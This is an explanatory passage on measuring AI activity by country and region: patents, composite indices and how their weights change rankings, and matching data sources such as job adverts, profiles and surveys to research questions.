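The country with the most AI publications or patents does not necessarily have the most influential ones. China leads in the number of AI patents, but the United States has more high-impact ones, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026). China's AI research is highly cited as well as plentiful, accounting for 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

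Patents are less useful for comparing small regions, because few firms have any. Weltevreden describes research by Castellacci that used AI-related trademarks instead. More firms had AI trademarks than AI patents, but still too few to represent AI adoption in a region.

### Composite indices

A composite index combines many indicators into one score. *Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) describes Stanford's version, which covers 36 countries and has 42 indicators in eight groups. The groups include research, the economy, diversity, responsible AI, and policy and governance. A country's score can therefore rise because of a new policy even if nobody there builds more AI.

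Stanford HAI's *United States, China, and United Kingdom Lead the Global AI Ranking* puts the United States first in the 2024 edition of the ranking, followed by China, the United Kingdom and India. In a later edition, India had overtaken the United Kingdom. NDTV's *India Ranks 3rd in AI Competitiveness After US and China* gives the top three scores as 78.6 for the United States, 36.95 for China and 21.59 for India. India may have risen because it improved, because the United Kingdom declined or because the method changed. Finding out which would require comparing the individual indicators in both editions.

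Any composite needs weights, which set how much each indicator counts. A simple index with two of the indicators from the five-country table shows their effect. The United Kingdom had slightly more newly funded AI companies than China in 2025 (172 against 161), but China had more than twice as much private investment. To put both indicators on the same scale, divide each country's figure by the American one and multiply by 100:

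| | United Kingdom | China | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly funded companies | 8.8 | 8.2 | United Kingdom |
| Private investment | 2.1 | 4.3 | China |
| Index, 50% companies and 50% investment | 5.4 | 6.3 | China |
| Index, 90% companies and 10% investment | 8.1 | 7.9 | United Kingdom |

The United Kingdom overtakes China when companies have a weight of about 80%, but that threshold also depends on the scale. If the index used ranks instead, the United Kingdom would be second for companies and third for investment, and China the reverse. The two would tie at equal weights, and the United Kingdom would lead if companies counted for more than half.

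India ranks ahead of Germany under any weighting of these two indicators because it has higher totals on both. Per-head figures would put Germany ahead. Stanford's tool lets users choose between totals and per-head figures, and small countries such as Singapore rank higher on per-head figures.

Someone using a composite index should look for countries whose rank changes little under different reasonable weights. If two countries often swap places, it is better to treat them as tied. The individual indicators are usually more informative for a specific question, such as where to recruit AI engineers.

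### Which source to use for which question

| Question | Best starting point | Essential check |
|---|---|---|
| How many people build AI? | Job adverts weighted by employment, with profiles as a second estimate | Hand-label samples from both, including adverts in large non-technical occupations |
| Is demand for AI skills growing? | Job adverts | Apply one keyword list to every year and measure its precision in the first and last |
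| How many firms use AI? | A representative business survey | Read the exact question and check whether the figure gives more weight to large firms |
| How many people use AI tools? | A survey of workers | Check how often they use the tools and how the survey recruited them |
| Which regions specialise in AI? | AI share of local job adverts | Repeat the ranking without remote jobs and compare it with profiles |

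To estimate the **number of AI builders**, it is better to use both job adverts and online profiles, because their errors have different causes. The advert estimate depends on new jobs resembling existing ones, and the profile estimate leaves out people who don't have a profile. If the estimates are, for example, 14,000 and 18,000, the researcher should report both unless a labelled sample gives a reason to prefer one.

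Linking individual records could also help estimate how many builders are missing from both sources. Suppose a city has 600 AI builders with professional profiles and 300 with public code, and 150 people are in both groups. Half of the people with public code have profiles, so if the same is true of all AI builders, the city has about 1,200:

estimated total = number in source A × number in source B ÷ number in both

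In practice, people who publish code may be more likely than others to keep a profile, in which case the true total would be higher than 1,200. If a program failed to match 50 of the 150 people who appear in both sources, the estimate would rise to 1,800.

Job adverts suit questions about **new demand** because they are the only one of the four sources that records what employers want before they hire. The AI share of adverts can rise because other hiring has fallen, so a researcher should also report the number of AI adverts, ideally from a fixed set of sites.

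For **firm adoption**, job adverts are a poor substitute for a survey because they mostly identify firms that hire people with AI skills. But unlike the BTOS's yes-or-no question, they can show which firms are investing in their own AI teams. The BTOS's added questions about particular business functions give more detail on how firms use AI.

For **tool adoption**, estimates can differ more than threefold depending on who counts as a user. Allen reports that 41% of American workers used generative AI at work in November 2025, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. For programming tools, traces of AI in public code can supplement a survey. These traces miss many apps that people build by describing what they want to an AI system, because the code may never appear in a public repository, as Weltevreden notes.

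A second source is especially important for a regional ranking because a single employer can change a small area's position. If an area ranks third by job adverts and 30th by profiles, the researcher should read some of the adverts and see who posted them. Company websites are another possible check, but Weltevreden warns that they describe the whole firm. If a bank uses AI at its Frankfurt headquarters and reports this on its website, a website-based measure could also count a small-town branch where nobody uses it.
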